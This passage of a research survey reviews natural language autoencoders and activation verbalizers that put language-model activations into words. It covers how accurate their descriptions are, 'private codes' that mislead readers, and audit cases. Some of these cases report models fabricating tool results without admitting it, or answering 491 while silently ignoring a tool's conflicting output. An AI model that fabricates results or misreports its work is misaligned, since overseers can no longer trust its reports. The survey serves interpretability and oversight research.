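3. The training algorithm makes the descriptions with the smallest errors more likely, and a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far.
4. In the same step, the reconstructor learns to bring its estimates closer to the originals.

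If h is an activation, ĥ the reconstructor's estimate and h̄ the average activation, the error and the score are

error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

FVE = 1 − error / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

To see how the score behaves, suppose activations consist of just two numbers, and the frog's activation is (1, 0) when a car is close and (0, 1) when the road is empty. Both have length 1, as in the real method, which rescales every activation. If the two situations are equally common, the average activation is (0.5, 0.5), and its squared distance from each of the two activations is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.

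| Estimates for "car close" and "road empty" | Average squared error | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.32 | 1 − 0.32/0.50 = 0.36 |
| (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8) | 0.13 | 1 − 0.13/0.50 = 0.74 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 2.00 | 1 − 2.00/0.50 = −3 |

In the last row, the verbalizer mixes up the two situations, which is worse than always guessing the average, so the score is negative. The second and third rows are close to the results reported by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, whose NLAs typically had an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. FVE rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount.

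The warm start calls for some caution because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote its summaries from the text alone. They are guesses about what a model might be attending to, much as the *Frogger* players' remarks were about what a person would have been thinking. A verbalizer that has had only the warm start has learned to write what a sensible observer would write. Only the reinforcement learning rewards descriptions for fitting the particular activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, and the verbalizer still writes in the summaries' style, short paragraphs with bold headings, at the end of training.

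Training needs the warm start because the reconstruction error doesn't penalize unreadable text. In some early runs without it, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Even with the warm start, an NLA's readable descriptions contain confabulations.

NLAs also take a lot of compute to train and run. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or about 576 GPU-hours. Karvonen and colleagues needed 90 GPU-hours to train an oracle for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing a 10,000-token transcript in full would take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical for much longer transcripts.

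Most of those descriptions are probably unnecessary. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, generated 4.7 million of them to find which positions are worth describing. A simple classifier ranked positions by the structure of the chat, such as whose turn a token belongs to and how far along it is. On three of four datasets, describing only the top 5% was at least 95.8% as likely to produce a description of the threat, such as a planted instruction, as describing every position. On the fourth, which contained lies spread over whole conversations, the figure was 81.3%.

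### Does the text describe the model or its input?

Researchers usually already have the target model's input, so a verbalizer is useful only if it provides information beyond that input. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether verbalizers do this. They define privileged information as information that is accessible from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

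They started with a benchmark that earlier papers had used to show that verbalizers work. The target processes a phrase about the United States, for example, and the verbalizer has to name the currency from the activations. Li and colleagues added a control that gave an ordinary copy of the same model the phrase and the question as text, with no activations. These are the shares of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of fact:

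| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text and question only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The trained verbalizer did no better than a model that had no access to the target's internals. Pan and colleagues had reported that their verbalizer beat simpler readers of activations on this benchmark by more than 30 percentage points. That comparison between methods is fair, but each method could have succeeded by working out that the phrase was about the United States and then recalling the dollar.

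Li and colleagues invented people with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes to separate the two models' knowledge. They trained only the target on the biographies. In the first version, the attributes matched the stereotypes associated with each name, and the LatentQA verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the attributes among the people, this fell to 3%. When both the names and the attributes were made-up words, none of the verbalizer's answers were right for any attribute. With the shuffled biographies, its answers fitted the original, stereotypical attributes better than the ones the target had learned, so it was describing its own associations with the names.

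In another experiment with the roles reversed, the verbalizer had learned the biographies and the target had not. The target knew none of the facts, so a faithful verbalizer should have got nothing right. The LatentQA verbalizer named the correct attribute 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes did so 24% to 50% of the time. Some of these correct answers may have been lucky guesses from a short list of possible values.

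Despite these results, verbalizers may still be able to convey privileged information. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled biographies and found that broader training helped. Accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% for the open models, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Those oracles had never received activations from a model trained on the biographies, and the prompt contained only a name. These accuracies are low, but stereotypes shouldn't help with shuffled attributes, so the oracles were probably detecting some of what the target models had learned.

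Anyone who reports that a verbalizer has discovered something about a model should therefore rule out the simpler explanations. The experiments suggest four controls:

- Give an ordinary copy of the model the same text and question, without activations.
- Ask the verbalizer the same question with no activation injected.
- Use facts that only one of the two models knows, or questions that they answer differently.
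- Keep the text identical and change only the target's internal state.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) shows why the second control matters. The paper tested an oracle for Qwen3 32B on subjects that Chinese models avoid, such as the 1989 events at Tiananmen Square. The oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no activations. Its training seems to have weakened the model's tendency to censor these subjects, so it was answering from its own knowledge. A researcher who ran the oracle only with activations could easily have concluded that it had found the censored information in them.

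### Text inversion

A verbalizer can use the activation and still tell readers only what they could learn from the transcript. In text inversion, it recovers the words that the target was processing and then comments on them. For example, "A car is close" might only paraphrase the board description that the verbalizer decoded. The claim would be correct about content, but it wouldn't help explain why the frog moved.

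Activations preserve enough of the input text that a model can answer questions from a reconstruction of it. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the target model's input from its activations, then gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary language model. This two-step method and the LatentQA verbalizer were both right 64% of the time across the six kinds of fact. Training particularly encourages activation oracles to reconstruct the input, since about 600,000 of their million training examples reward them for writing the tokens near an activation.

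Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs partly copy their input, sometimes quoting whole sentences from the context. They argue that an NLA can't reproduce the entire input, because its descriptions are shorter than 500 tokens and the training texts were longer. But it could still copy the last few sentences, which may be enough to make a verbalizer's descriptions seem well informed.

Jakkli and colleagues designed tests whose answers could not be inferred from nearby text. In one, Qwen3 32B received either a complete maths problem or a version with information missing, such as a question about a swimming pool's floor area that omitted the length and width. They looked for neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the reasoning for both versions. Because the model's situation differed between the two, an oracle that detects the situation should have given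 different answers. The oracle they tested gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified the missing information, and 59% of the time it reported that something was missing when nothing was.

The activations over such bland phrases may not record what is missing, in which case no verbalizer could have found it, or they may record it in a form that the oracle can't verbalize. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can verbalize. Because the two can differ, an oracle's failure to mention something is weak evidence that the activation doesn't represent it.

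In another test, Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle why the model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific. After they removed the cases where a language model could work out the reason from the preceding text, about 5% were left. They then edited the earlier reasoning so that the model changed course for a different reason, but kept the tokens that the oracle received the same. The oracle sometimes updated its answer correctly, but only by repeating a keyword from just before those tokens. In a problem about checking a multiplication, for example, its answer changed from algebra to digits when "units digit" appeared immediately before them.

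However, text inversion can't explain one result. The researchers steered the model towards talking like a pirate, but too weakly for the change to show in its text. A language model that read the text found nothing unusual, while the oracle detected the change.

Bauer and colleagues argue that some of the poor results came from how people used the oracles. On a task about why Qwen3-8B was going to backtrack, an oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation and 2.10 when given the last 50, which was better than Qwen3-8B itself did with the full text. They also attribute near-chance results on yes-or-no questions to the oracles' habit of answering "No". But that habit doesn't by itself lower an AUROC, so it doesn't fully explain why Jakkli and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.60 for detecting answers that give in to the user. That figure is rough because the test had only 20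 prompts.

Bauer and colleagues also rewrote the training questions to make text inversion less rewarding. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a chain of thought in two and writes a question about the second part. The question must be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Replacing LatentQA with these questions raised an oracle's average score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and further changes raised it to 0.435. They call the capability gains marginal, and the improved oracles still hallucinate often. Sonnet's questions also rest on guesses about what the activations contain, so some may reward guessing as the old ones did.

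Zhao and colleagues make text inversion an explicit first step. Their verbalizer reconstructs the source text from activations without seeing the question, and a separate model answers using only that reconstruction. A reader can inspect the reconstruction to see whether an error arose in recovering the text or in answering the question. With Llama 3.1 8B, this method scored 0.61, compared with 0.48 for LatentQA and 0.42 for an activation oracle. However, 28% of the reconstructions consisted largely of repeated phrases, which made them harder to read. Because the score measures agreement with the source text, it shows how much of the input survives in an activation, but not whether the activation holds anything beyond the input.

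The clearest evidence that verbalizers can report information that isn't in the text comes from Torrielli and colleagues, who kept the text fixed and changed the model. They fine-tuned three versions of each of four base models, each version to conceal a different word (moon, ship or snow). They then gave all three versions the same prompts, which contained none of these words, and applied the original base model's NLA without retraining it. At positions where the text was identical, the descriptions named the model's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another version's word at most 2.8% of the time. Neither text inversion nor the verbalizer's general knowledge can explain this difference, because the text and the verbalizer were the same for all three versions.

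The models had been trained to hint at that word, so it was probably prominent in their activations. A motive or plan that no one had deliberately trained into a model could be much less prominent. The test also checks only one word in each description, so the other claims could be false without changing the result.

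## What reconstruction shows about an explanation's truth

Training rewards an NLA for text that lets the reconstructor recover an activation. Successful reconstruction doesn't prove that the text is true, because a false description can still lead the reconstructor to the right numbers. In the second half of 2026, several groups measured how badly reconstruction can fail as a test of truth.

Researchers could properly check only claims about the input text. Anyone can read a passage to see whether it mentions a Korean king, but there is usually nothing to check against when a description states that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Nearly all published error rates for NLAs are therefore about the input text, although auditors mostly care about the model's thinking.

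### Identifying an activation without describing it

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued that a description only has to pick out the right activation for reconstruction to succeed. They imagine a description with two parts. The first identifies the activation by stating that it occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". The second characterizes what the activation does by stating that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, we could delete the second part, or replace it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and recover the activation about as well.

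In practice, every word probably shifts the estimate a little, and Šekrst and Geld allow for this. They argue that a clause affects the score only through where it moves the estimate, so a false clause that moves it to the right place scores as well as a true one. They compare this to a police line-up, where a witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to pick him out and still be wrong about what he did that night.

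Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a related result that also covers claims about the input. In the two-number *Frogger* example, an NLA that wrote "car close" and "road empty" in the right places had an FVE of 0.74. If the verbalizer swaps the two phrases and the reconstructor swaps them back before making its estimates, the estimates don't change, so the FVE is still 0.74. But anyone who reads "road empty" will now believe the road is empty when a car is close.

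In general, let V(h) be the text that the verbalizer writes for activation h, R(z) the estimate that the reconstructor makes from text z, and s any one-to-one relabelling of texts. The relabelled pair is

V′(h) = s(V(h)) and R′(z) = R(s⁻¹(z))

and therefore

R′(V′(h)) = R(s⁻¹(s(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The estimates are unchanged, so any score that depends only on them is the same for both pairs. Whether a reader learns the truth depends on whether the pair uses words the way the reader does.

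The proof shows only what could happen. NLA training starts from summaries in ordinary English, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to them, so we might hope its words mostly keep their usual meanings.

### Evidence that the words carry meaning

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence for this. They tested NLAs for three Claude models in five settings where they could anticipate what an activation should hold. The descriptions did better on these tests as reconstruction improved, though some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test for Claude Opus 4.6. A language model that had the full input would also do well on all five tests. The results therefore show that training puts more information into the descriptions, but not that a reader who has the transcript would learn anything new from them.

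They also checked whether odd wording in the verbalizer's descriptions carried hidden information. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling the order of their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the gap didn't widen during training. The reconstructor therefore apparently relies on what the descriptions mean, but they could still be false. If the verbalizer and reconstructor had come to use "market" for a forest, a paraphrase that said "bazaar" might work just as well.

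The most direct evidence comes from steering the model with an edited explanation:

1. Take the verbalizer's description of an activation and edit it.
2. Have the reconstructor turn the original and the edited version into estimated activations.
3. Subtract one from the other: Δ = R(edited) − R(original).
4. Add the difference to the target model's activation h at a chosen strength α: h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖.

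In one experiment, Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", normally ending the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then steered the model with the difference between the activations reconstructed from the edited and original descriptions. At sufficient strength, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

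The edited description contained the word "mouse", so steering might just have made the model more likely to write that word. Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalized. Steering with the difference at a single token produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector. The original even-number behaviour is fragile, however, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

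Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading. The researchers had written a penalty for even numbers into the description, so the vector they added may simply have conveyed that penalty to the model, much as a prompt would. Some state at that token clearly affects the choice, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs. Steering would affect each of these in the same way.

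Steering also tests only the words that the researchers edit. The descriptions of the poem referred to lines that were not in the prompt, and successful steering towards "mouse" does not support those references.

Researchers have since used edited explanations to steer models. *VERS* (2026) builds one steering direction from edited descriptions of a single reasoning trace and adds it at paragraph boundaries while a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, is reasoning. The direction can be useful for steering even if the descriptions it came from are false.

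### Deleting and flipping claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLAs made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training. Most of the false claims were related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a real chronicle that the passage did not mention. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) report that the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims were right 64% of the time about themes, 28% about named entities and 24% about details. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read NLA output for repeated themes and distrust single details.

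To test whether the reconstructor could identify the false claims, they also deleted one claim at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error grew. Deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but relevant claims increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both differences were noisy, so the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

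Šekrst and Geld see this pattern as support for their argument. They reason that a measure of truth would treat all false claims alike, but this one favours the relevant ones, as a measure of closeness would. They add that if training penalized false claims, their number should fall, and it doesn't. All of the deleted claims were about the input, so the experiment did not test claims about the model's thinking.

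Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, used a sharper test, which changes a claim to a false alternative and leaves everything else alone. The score is

r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

where cos is the cosine similarity between the estimate and the activation (1 if they point in the same direction) and the floor is its average for mismatched pairs. A claim counts as grounded if flipping it lowers r by more than a threshold. If a description scores 0.84, and 0.83 after "Chicago" becomes "Boston", the drop of 0.01 is below even the lowest threshold of 0.02, so the claim about Chicago is ungrounded.

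Dingeto flipped 1,517 specific claims from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, whose descriptions had an average score of 0.84. Only 4.2% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. The ungrounded claims could still be true, but getting them wrong would have barely lowered the verbalizer's score.

The figure of about 2% is a lower bound, because the test often misses real dependence. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, the method recovered that topic only 28% of the time. Editing mistakes can also inflate the figure. One language model that Dingeto tried as an editor changed exactly one claim only 68.4% of the time, and its oversized edits raised the share of grounded claims about sevenfold. The final results use an editor that changed exactly one claim 99.3% of the time.

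The reconstructor could hardly depend on details that the activation doesn't hold. Dingeto trained simple classifiers, called probes, directly on the activations. After correction for chance, they recovered specific facts about 6% of the time and the gist of the text about 18% of the time. This fits the finding that NLAs are more accurate about themes than about details. Changes to the whole description point the same way:

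| Change to the description | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Minor words such as "the" masked | 0.72 |
| Synonyms substituted | 0.70 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 |
| Content words masked | 0.04 |

### Private codes

In ordinary text, it is hard to know exactly what an activation should contain. Dingeto therefore trained small models on stories made from a template, each with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The activation came from a point after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending, so it could not contain the last two.

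In one story, Mia was in the forest with a compass. The NLA's description had her at the market with a mirror, where she went on to paint and found a shell. It scored 0.94. These are the effects of flipping each word:

| Word in the description | True of the story? | Drop in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| market | No | 0.10 |
| mirror | No | 0.11 |
| paint | No | 0.14 |
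| shell | No | 0.00 |

The reconstructor depended on three false words, "market", "mirror" and "paint", and hardly at all on the true one. The verbalizer and reconstructor evidently used these three words in ways that no reader would guess. Dingeto calls this a private code. "Paint" is the clearest case, because the activation contained no information about the activity for the word to describe. Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training.

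To confirm that a code is specific to one pair of verbalizer and reconstructor, Dingeto swapped in an independent reconstructor that had never received that verbalizer's descriptions. In the parts of the story where codes appeared, the share of claims that counted as grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, whereas fewer of them would have if the new reconstructor were simply worse.

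Private codes also occur outside toy stories, but they don't seem to be the main source of false claims there. Denamganaï similarly swapped the reconstructors of two released NLAs. For Qwen2.5-7B, an outside reconstructor did no worse than the original. For Gemma-3-12B, the original interpreted some descriptions better, which suggests some private conventions. Both NLAs had serious trouble conveying which claims were true.

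Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model instead of the NLA. Rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims had mostly taught it to rearrange its sentences, and pulling the target's activations towards their reconstructions erased information from them. The method that worked, RECAP, adds simple predictors to the target model during its own training:

loss = language-modelling loss + w · prediction loss

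The predictors have to recover chosen facts from an activation, so the model learns to keep those facts in a form that is easy to read. NLAs trained afterwards on the toy models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, without any codes. The models became only 0.001 nats worse at predicting text. In the same story, the NLA now correctly placed Mia in the forest with a compass, and flipping any of these words lowered the score by about 0.33.

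RECAP worked less well on Pythia-160M, a small model trained on ordinary text. The NLA's claims that one of the chosen words had occurred were right 44% to 46% of the time, compared with 6% without RECAP. Developers have to choose the facts in advance and cannot add RECAP to a finished model. They also lose most of the benefit within a few hundred steps of further training unless they keep the predictors. The method shows only that an activation stores a fact. Changing the stored facts barely affected what the model did, so a true description of them would not explain its behaviour.

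### Training an NLA on false statements

Zhang and Turner changed the summaries that Claude writes for the warm start to find out how much of the finished NLA depends on them. In the simplest test, they ended every summary for a Qwen2.5-7B NLA with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 iterations.

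They then had Claude use metaphors to express a love of Carthage in the summaries. After 200 iterations, only 0.6% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage. Descriptions are limited to 150 tokens, so words that don't help the reconstructor leave less room for words that do. The drop is reassuring about biases unrelated to the text.

False statements that vary with the text are another matter. Zhang and Turner told Claude to work out the most important features of each text and then to write related nonsense instead. Claude Opus 4.8 judged how many of the resulting NLA's claims were true of the text:

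| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

An NLA whose claims were more than 99% false thus reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. This NLA is close to a real example of Denamganaï's relabelled pair, which is a mathematical construction. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary NLA less accurate, even as its reconstructions improved.

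Zhang and Turner offer two explanations, which could both be true. The first is that reconstruction may depend mostly on a few true words. Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to write only falsehoods. An NLA whose warm start used just the final paragraph of each summary, which covers that last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The second is that the false claims may depend on the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn. If Claude tends to invent a book about exercise whenever a text describes a gym routine, "a book about exercise" is good evidence of a gym routine.

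These were small NLAs, trained on 20,000 documents. Even the ordinary one was far less accurate than the Opus 4.6 NLA, although the Opus NLA had a lower FVE, at 0.61. So a higher FVE doesn't indicate greater accuracy when we compare different NLAs either.

### Useful descriptions with mostly unsupported claims

Lek and colleagues separately measured the usefulness and accuracy of descriptions from the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. To measure usefulness, they gave a judge model only a description and had it answer questions about the source text and pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates. To measure accuracy, they had a judge compare each claim in the description with the source text.

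| Target model | Questions about the text | True continuation | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The descriptions convey more than a text's topic. Lek and colleagues paired texts such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked who lent the book. After their own NLAs had gone through the warm start, a text's own description made the correct answer roughly 2 to 3 times as probable as the description of the paired text did. A few hundred training steps raised this ratio to between 3 and 11.

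When they retrained NLAs for three models, false claims and writing defects increased with FVE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed flat, and Zhang and Turner had found that the rate of true claims fell. The models and judges differed, so the exact trend remains uncertain, but none of the three groups found that ordinary training made the descriptions more accurate.

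A useful description is not enough for a reader to catch a false account of a model. Denamganaï wrote a true account of each conversation and several close rivals with one or two altered claims, then measured how well a judge could pick the true one. The score is 0% if the evidence helps no more than evidence from the wrong conversation, and 100% for perfect ranking. A language model judging from the NLA's description scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. With the transcript, it scored 92% to 100%. Readers were much better at identifying which conversation a description came from, scoring 58% to 74% for Qwen. Šekrst and Geld's argument predicts this gap, and Denamganaï traces it to training that never requires a description to rule out a similar but false account.

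### What squared error misses

Lek and colleagues also found that a description can give true information about an activation without improving its reconstruction. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1), and a description truthfully narrows it to "horizontal". The reconstructor must output a single vector of length 1. If it outputs "right", the squared error is 0 half of the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. Without any description, the same output has errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the description doesn't reduce the average error even though it halves the possibilities.

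The lowest expected error for any description is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Right and left cancel out, and so do all four directions together, so μ is zero in both cases.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description:

x = a · h + b · noise, with a² + b² = 1

The reconstructor has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between "right" and "up", the explanation "horizontal" rules out "up" and improves the estimate. The reward sums this benefit over many noise levels. In the example, the total is about log 2 (0.69 nats), the value of reducing four possibilities to two.

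| Target model and method | Questions about the text | Predicting the model's behaviour | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary NLA | 79.7% | 74.9% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 72.9% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B, ordinary NLA | 84.2% | 82.4% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 84.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
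| Apertus-v1.5-8B, ordinary NLA | 77.5% | 73.6% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 69.6% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA made 9 to 17 percentage points fewer unsupported claims, with little consistent change in usefulness, but most of its claims were still unsupported. The four-direction example doesn't explain the improvement, because it shows how true information can go unrewarded and doesn't address false information that goes unpunished. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward can still favour unsupported wording, and that other differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the improvement to the reward alone.

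### Rewarding accuracy directly

In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA of Qwen3-8B using a judge model to reward true claims and penalize false ones. When they applied this reward throughout training, false claims became rarer, but largely because the descriptions became vague. For a text about a Korean language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA invented a Korean club at Loyola in Chicago, while the one trained with the judge throughout described an "academic event or presentation announcement" that probably took place at a university. Adding the reward only for a final 50 iterations worked better, making the checkable claims substantially more accurate with little extra vagueness and no clear loss on other tests except a weaker response to injected concepts.

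The judge checks claims against the text and against several continuations sampled from the model. It neither rewards nor penalizes claims about the model's inner state. Training with this judge could therefore make an NLA more accurate about everything a reader can check without making it more accurate about what the model is thinking. Readers would then find its claims about the model's thinking more convincing because its checkable claims had improved.

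Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether NLAs reveal knowledge that a model has but doesn't report. They used three facts about the author of a text: a blogger's age, a book's historical period, and an essay writer's native language. Under nearly all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when given the NLA's descriptions than when given the text itself. This result is better evidence of usefulness than tests that anyone with the transcript could pass. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model would have less to gain.

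Every ability they measured improved during the first 100 training iterations. After that, some kept improving, while the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's historical period or a plausible method for solving a maths problem, even though reconstruction was still getting better. Bazzani and Mossing see three reasons why useful information may be missing from a description:

- The activation may not hold it.
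- The activation may hold it, but mentioning it may not help reconstruction enough to be worth the space.
- Training may reward mentioning it, but the verbalizer may not have learned to do so yet.

The declines fit the middle explanation best. If that explanation is right, longer training would make the problem worse. It might still help with secret words and injected concepts, which the NLAs kept getting better at reporting.

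### Claims about the model's thinking

A few experiments come closer to testing NLA descriptions of the model itself. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks, such as looking up a record, with a broken tool, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. Some NLA descriptions of the invented part contained phrases such as "mock license records". A judge found such signs in only about 1% of descriptions from transcripts without a fabrication, so the phrases do reflect a real difference between the two kinds of transcript. They may show that the model recognised its own invention, or only that the invented record resembles placeholder data. The results also varied too much between training runs for the researchers to compare versions of the NLA with this test.

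The transcript also can't show whether a hint caused the model's answer. Bazzani and Mossing suspected, partly because of CHIVE's negative result, that activations hold little information about this. Denamganaï found that the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B do hold it. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint. A probe has the advantage of being trained for that one question, whereas an NLA has to select what to include.

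Outside such experiments, Šekrst and Geld want NLA users to report what identifies an activation separately from claims about what it does, and to label those claims as hypotheses until someone tests them. They also suggest using the error rate for checkable claims as a lower bound on the error rate for the rest. This seems too strong, because being hard to check doesn't make a claim more likely to be false, and claims about the model's thinking may be closer to themes, which NLAs get right more often, than to details. The known error rate is a sensible starting estimate, but the rate for the other claims could be higher or lower.

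They also propose an easy way to test a claim. A researcher edits the claim and, if the reconstruction doesn't change, marks it as unverified. If the reconstruction does change, the researcher steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and checks whether the behaviour changes as the claim implies. To test whether a model is softening bad news, for example, a researcher could change the description to "delivering bad news bluntly" and see whether the model becomes blunter.

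Their own objection to the reward experiment applies here too. A vector that carries the idea of bluntness might make almost any model blunter, even if the original activation had nothing to do with softening, so a positive result would do little to confirm the claim, though a negative one would count against it. Removing whatever part of the activation corresponds to softening, and adding nothing in its place, would be more informative. If the description is wrong and there is no such part, the model's behaviour should stay the same.

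## Explanations in investigations of production models

Before releasing a model, a company looks for faulty behaviour and tries to find the causes. Besides using a reconstruction score, investigators can check an explanation by searching the training data, running other tools or changing the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and published several of the cases.

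### Replies in the wrong language

Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, as if the model had classified the user as a non-native English speaker. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

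They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model began writing in it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. An NLA that mentioned foreign languages at random would have named the wrong ones about as often as the right one.

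The early mentions also led the researchers to suspect that the cause was training examples that paired an English translation of a foreign-language prompt with an untranslated reply. To do well on such examples, a model has to guess the original language from English text. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

This is probably the strongest of the published cases, because the faulty data exist whether or not the NLA's descriptions are right. Finding the data doesn't quite prove that they caused the switching, which would require retraining the model without them. It also doesn't show whether the model held any belief about the user, since the model might have learned to respond to a weak cue in Russian without forming one.

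In another case, Opus 4.6's calculations for a maths problem kept giving 24, but it repeatedly wrote 48 as the answer. Before using the NLA, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers attached. The NLA's descriptions then helped them trace the behaviour to training data. Karvonen and colleagues' guessing test suggests that researchers may often be able to form such hypotheses before using an NLA.

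### A tool that returned the wrong number

Automated tests had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's output when it was surprising. In one example, a user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions told it to report results accurately. They also said that the user could not see the tool's output.

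The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on this stored answer. Attribution graphs, which trace how parts of a computation influence the output, supported this explanation. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem. When the model wrote its answer, it drew on both the stored result and the tool's result, but more strongly on the stored one. Attribution graphs are built without a verbalizer, so a verbalizer's guess could not have influenced them.

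The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. The graph doesn't test this conclusion, which depends on the absence of deception from the earlier descriptions, and that absence is weak evidence. The case therefore supports the account of how the model got 491 well, but gives much less support to the claim that it didn't plan to deceive.

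Both this case and the language case are successes. They show that an NLA can help an investigation, but not how often it does, because there is no count of the descriptions that misled investigators.

### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

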